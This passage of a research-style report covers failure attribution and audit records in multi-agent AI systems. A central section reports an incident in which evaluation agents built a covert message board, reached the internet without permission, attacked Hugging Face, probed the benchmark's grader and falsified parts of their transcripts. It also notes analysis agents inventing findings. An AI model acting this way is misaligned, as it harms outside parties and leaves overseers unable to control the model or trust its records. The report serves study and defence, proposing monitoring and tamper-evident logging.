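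| Correct only the later omission | Fails | Works |
| Correct both | Works | Works |
| Decisive error | None | Coder's omission |
| Shapley shares | Half each | Half each |

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes listing every smallest set of corrections that makes the run succeed. The list has one entry for the phone numbers, containing both corrections, and two entries for the double bookings, with one correction each. A developer can see from the list how much has to change and where there is a choice.

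Li and colleagues tested the idea on 90 artificial cases and on 24 runs of a four-agent team using a small language model. Replaying one correction at a time missed every repair that needed two changes, but replaying suitable pairs as well found the complete list of repairs in every case. However, they had planted the faults and already had the correct messages to replace them with, and a developer investigating a real failure wouldn't have those messages.

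The number of continuations needed to test combinations also grows quickly. A run with 50 suspicious steps has 1,225 pairs, so testing every step and pair 20 times would take 25,500 continuations. Li and colleagues roughly halved the number of replays in their tests by using a graph of which messages influenced which others. When they hid 10% of the graph's links, the share of cases with a complete and correct list fell from 100% to 55%. Their method also considers a pair only if neither step influenced the other, so it would miss a case in which both the planner's specification and the code based on it needed correcting.

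### Dividing responsibility

An evaluator can divide responsibility for a failure among several steps. One way is to use the Shapley value from game theory, which means adding the corrections in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes. The second correction gets all the credit in the phone number case, where both are needed, and the first gets it all in the double booking case, where either is enough. Each case has two possible orders, and each correction gets full credit in one of them, so every omission has a half share of the responsibility.

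Shah tested this on an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, as with the double bookings. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, and their sum was close to the correct total of 0.91. Shares are fairer than blaming one step for a joint failure, but two equal shares don't show whether a developer has to fix both omissions or only one, which is what the developer most needs to know.

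DCFA handles joint failures by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In one example, a web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions from a programming language, the orchestrator passed them on, and a third agent made up an answer. DCFA attributed the failure to the third agent because correcting either of the others apparently wouldn't have been enough. But this is a prediction, because a language model simulated the corrected runs. DCFA also measures each correction on top of all the earlier ones, so the blame would depend on the order of the steps. All the credit would go to the later correction in the phone number example and to the earlier one in the double booking example.

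### Reasonable agents under a bad rule

Sometimes no agent has made a mistake. Suppose two coding agents open the same file, one to add cancellations and the other to add payments. Both follow their instructions and write correct code. The harness keeps whichever version arrives last, in this case the one with payments, so the cancellation code is lost. Neither agent knows about the other's work or has a reason to check for it.

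Replay would still find a decisive step, because the page would have worked if the second coder to save had read the file again first. But if the coders had finished in the opposite order, the other one would have been blamed. The cause in both cases is the harness's rule for saving files. To test this, the evaluator can restore the state before either coder saves, leave their actions unchanged, and have the harness combine the two versions.

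Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The rule raised the success rate by about 27 percentage points over an unchanged rerun, even though no agent received a better model or prompt.

A rule that fixes one failed run can cause failures elsewhere. For example, a tester that rejected every page would prevent all double bookings, but no club would get a page. The evaluator therefore has to test the rule on new requests, including ones the team already handles well.

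For a developer, the best repair may be the change that prevents the most failures for the least work, regardless of which agent acted wrongly. But suppose a payment module from another company's agent fails, and the companies dispute who should pay. Replay may show that either the seller's agent or the club's tester could have prevented the failure, but settling the dispute also requires knowing which of them had agreed to check the module.

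## When the record is incomplete or false

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had set up in an internal software store. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

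Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from an outside inquiry. The outside report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Warnings that nobody connected

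OpenAI had evidence of the behaviour weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found agents using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI replaced the store, which removed the board. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the next day.

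According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered. More logging alone would not have fixed this, because some staff had already found the board. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI does not report a false alarm rate for this monitoring, and staff had already received one correct alert and let the evaluation continue.

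### How much the transcripts covered

The outside investigators worked mainly from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy contained 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which the investigators sorted into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The transcripts included the agents' raw written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these covered, they drew a random sample of board messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They could trace three of the 15 messages about the attack, and OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 such messages and put the coverage at roughly 30%.

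For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators sampled 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them, and identified the likely writer of six more. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97%. Resets of the agents' virtual machines had erased some of the rest. One agent noted in its reasoning that the board held messages it had written but did not remember sending.

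Comparing two records in this way is a good check on either, but it can't reveal activity missing from both. An agent that communicated only through another channel would have left nothing on the board to sample.

From the fuller set, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE" was part of the names of two agents, not a phase of a joint project as they had thought. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The order of two discoveries can therefore be uncertain where clock readings are sparse.

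### What the records show about coordination

A message that assigns work shows only that an agent sent it. The investigators matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, so they could also see whether anyone acted on an assignment. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. Some may have decided to join independently rather than being persuaded by other agents, since about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased model and many had similar tasks. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, only 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason.

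Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent could not have. In some cases this follows from the setup, because the information became available only after an individual agent's run had ended. Confirming the other cases would require a single-agent baseline, which the investigators couldn't obtain because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and blocked access to it. For the same reason, they couldn't restore an agent to an earlier state and test whether it would have joined without the board.

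### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark's tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained those answers.

In the sample of 100 agents, an AI classifier found an interest in the grader in 97 transcripts and in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so at least 86 agents expressed both. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and consider the two motives hard to separate. The evidence for both motives is good, but the 60–30 split is much less certain. The agents already had the answers, which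 is a better reason than the split to accept the outside account.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol because three people could not read so much text. The same model was behind about 5% of the agents involved. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the researchers didn't believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm it. Access to the transcripts had therefore expanded what they could observe by less than the number of transcripts suggests.

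The two reports disagree on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues say two, while OpenAI says 14.

### Six days on site

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

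OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and withheld details about the main model's training and the agents' budgets. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions was missing, but readers cannot check this. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

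Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the investigation had only three people and six days, and that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. How the investigators got the transcripts supports this objection. After two visits, they still lacked about 70% of the attack activity, and they got the rest because OpenAI chose to provide it. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but a less willing company could have stopped at 285 transcripts.

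Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) says that OpenAI's own report left most of the important questions unanswered, especially about the company's decisions and safety culture. The outside inquiry couldn't answer them because its terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

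### Unrecorded channels and records within the agents' reach

OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the software store. The agents also exchanged files through outside services. The investigators' scans suggested that these exchanges were a small share of the total, but they scanned mostly agents already known to have used the board.

An evaluator can look for unknown channels before an incident by giving each agent a different harmless marker. In the booking-page team, the evaluator might give each of four coders a different invented club motto. If one coder's motto appears in another's transcript, and no approved link carried it, the two must share an unrecorded channel. The test would miss coders that exchange information without repeating the motto.

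Even a recorded channel is weak evidence if the agents can alter the record. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues found only failed attempts to edit or delete messages, but they couldn't rule out a successful one. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI, however, reports that no attempt to tamper that it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report reconciles them.

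All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Successful large-scale falsification would be harder to detect, so not finding any is weak evidence that none occurred. The investigators reply, reasonably, that if it had occurred, they would expect to see some cases of intermediate severity too, and they found none.

A safer design keeps the recorder on a machine the agents can't reach and lets it add entries but never change them. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable, provided that someone keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere. These measures protect an entry only after the recorder has stored it, so the record can still contain entries that were false when they were written.

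### Causes that the written reasoning omits

The investigators searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to the misconduct, but none did so. Agents also rarely wrote about hiding from human reviewers. These counts measure only what the agents wrote, and an agent's written reasoning can omit a cause of its behaviour even if the agent isn't hiding anything.

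OpenAI's training records provide a likely example. During training, some agents had learned to share information through improvised channels and were rewarded for it. The rate of serious unauthorised communication rose sharply over one training run that contributed to the main model. When agents found the board in July, several wrote excitedly about an unexpected discovery. Their reasoning could describe that moment accurately and still leave out the training that made them likely to use the board. The terms of the outside inquiry excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

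Some causes can be found only by comparing many runs. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved. An agent might write that its task was impossible, but its transcript alone can't show how much this mattered. Time may explain part of the difference, since agents stop once they solve their tasks, while the others keep looking. OpenAI also found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent could do.

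Planting material, like the cheats in Vaid's experiments, can reveal an omitted cause more directly, but it requires access to the model. If the booking-page team's tester mentions the coder's confident note in only two of 100 runs, someone reading the transcripts will miss nearly all of the note's effect.

### When several organisations hold the logs

The Gradient Institute, where Reid and colleagues work, distinguishes three tiers of governance, according to how far anyone has authority over all the agents. The tier also affects who can assemble a complete record. For the booking-page team, the tiers might look like this:

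| Governance | Example | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The developer runs the planner, coder and tester | The developer holds all of them |
| Several organisations with agreed rules | A payment company's agent joins under a contract | Each company holds its own, and the contract can require both to keep and share them |
| No common authority | The coder buys a module from a stranger's agent | Each party holds its own and may refuse to share |

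The ExploitGym evaluation began in the top row, since OpenAI ran all the agents. Once the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and Hugging Face had the records of what happened on its servers. The two companies had made no arrangement for such a case.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

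The companies connected their records nine days after the main attack began, using details that both happened to have kept. Shared trace identifiers would probably not have helped, because the agents had no reason to send them and a company that followed OpenTelemetry's advice would have ignored identifiers from an unknown sender. A prior agreement could at least specify how long each company keeps its logs and whom to call.

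### Scoring whether a decision can be reconstructed

Suppose two evaluators each report that the booking-page team leaked no phone numbers in 120 runs. One kept every tool call, permission and monitor alert, while the other kept only the word "pass" for each run. An outsider can check only the first evaluator's result.

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a metric for this difference, called reconstructability. It asks whether the stored evidence is enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. Each of eight properties receives a score from 0 to 1:

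- whether the record shows the agent's action
- whether it shows the permission the agent had
- what the monitor could see
- which policy was in force
- who was responsible
- whether someone could replay the decision under changed conditions
- whether the evidence is sufficient for the claim
- whether signs that the agent recognised the test could confound the result

Unlike most failure attribution methods, which always name a culprit, this one can return the verdict "insufficient evidence".

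The software released so far uses a simpler score based on twelve fields. Solozobov applied it to four existing sets of evidence that looked alike, and they scored between 0.458 and 0.833. If all fields count equally and partial evidence earns half a point, that range is 5.5 to 10 points out of 12. None of the traces met the conditions for replay. In an artificial example of a release decision, the software blocked a version that scored 0.542 and passed one with better records that scored 0.667.

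These tests show that the score can distinguish fuller records from thinner ones. They used traces in general formats and only one real evaluation harness, with no new runs. Solozobov leaves actual replays and the full eight-property comparison across harnesses to a later version. A more informative test would check whether investigators, given runs with known causes, reconstruct the decisions more accurately when the score is higher.

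A single total can also hide a serious gap. If only the permission field is missing, the score may still be high, but nobody can tell whether the planner was authorised to publish the page. Solozobov therefore recommends reporting the separate scores alongside any safety claim. Even a complete record needs protection against tampering, because its entries can be false.

### Recovering authorship from the final text

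Sometimes no log survives, for example when someone copies a team's answer into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose implicit execution tracing, which puts evidence of authorship into the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes its model's token probabilities. The changes are too small for a reader to notice, but an auditor with the agents' keys can detect the pattern.

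The auditor gives each token j a score xⱼ(a), which measures how well it fits the key of agent a, then averages the scores over a window of w tokens starting at position t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × (xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)).

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch. To find where the author changes, the auditor looks for a lasting shift in the gap between the two highest averages.

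The window of tokens over which scores are averaged has to be long enough for the true author's average to stand out from the noise. Suppose the true author's tokens score 0.2 on average, everyone else's average 0, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. Over 25 tokens, the average has a standard error of 0.2, which is as large as the signal. Over 400 tokens, the standard error falls to 0.05, but a window that long will blur the boundaries between short contributions. A message as short as a tester's "fine by me" has too few tokens to attribute at all.

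Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations between agents arranged in a star, a chain and a tree. They also removed the agents' names from Who&When's logs and shuffled or merged the boundaries between messages, then used the recovered authorship to look for the agent and step behind each failure. They report accurate attribution with no loss of text quality. But even perfect recovery would only restore the information in the original logs, and existing methods often fail to find the decisive step even with that information.

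The method also identifies which agent worded a passage, which may not be the agent that had the idea. If the planner invents a rule and the coder rephrases it, the new sentence carries the coder's pattern. The order of passages in the final text doesn't show which agents communicated with each other.

Implicit execution tracing requires honest agents, a trusted auditor and control over how each model chooses its tokens. A developer who receives only finished text from a hosted model can't add the pattern without the provider's help. The method therefore suits the top two rows of the governance table much better than the third. Most messages on the agents' message board were short strings of abbreviations, which would also have left little room for the pattern. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some of the agents devised their own way to prove authorship with digital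 signatures. By 13 July, 19 had published keys.
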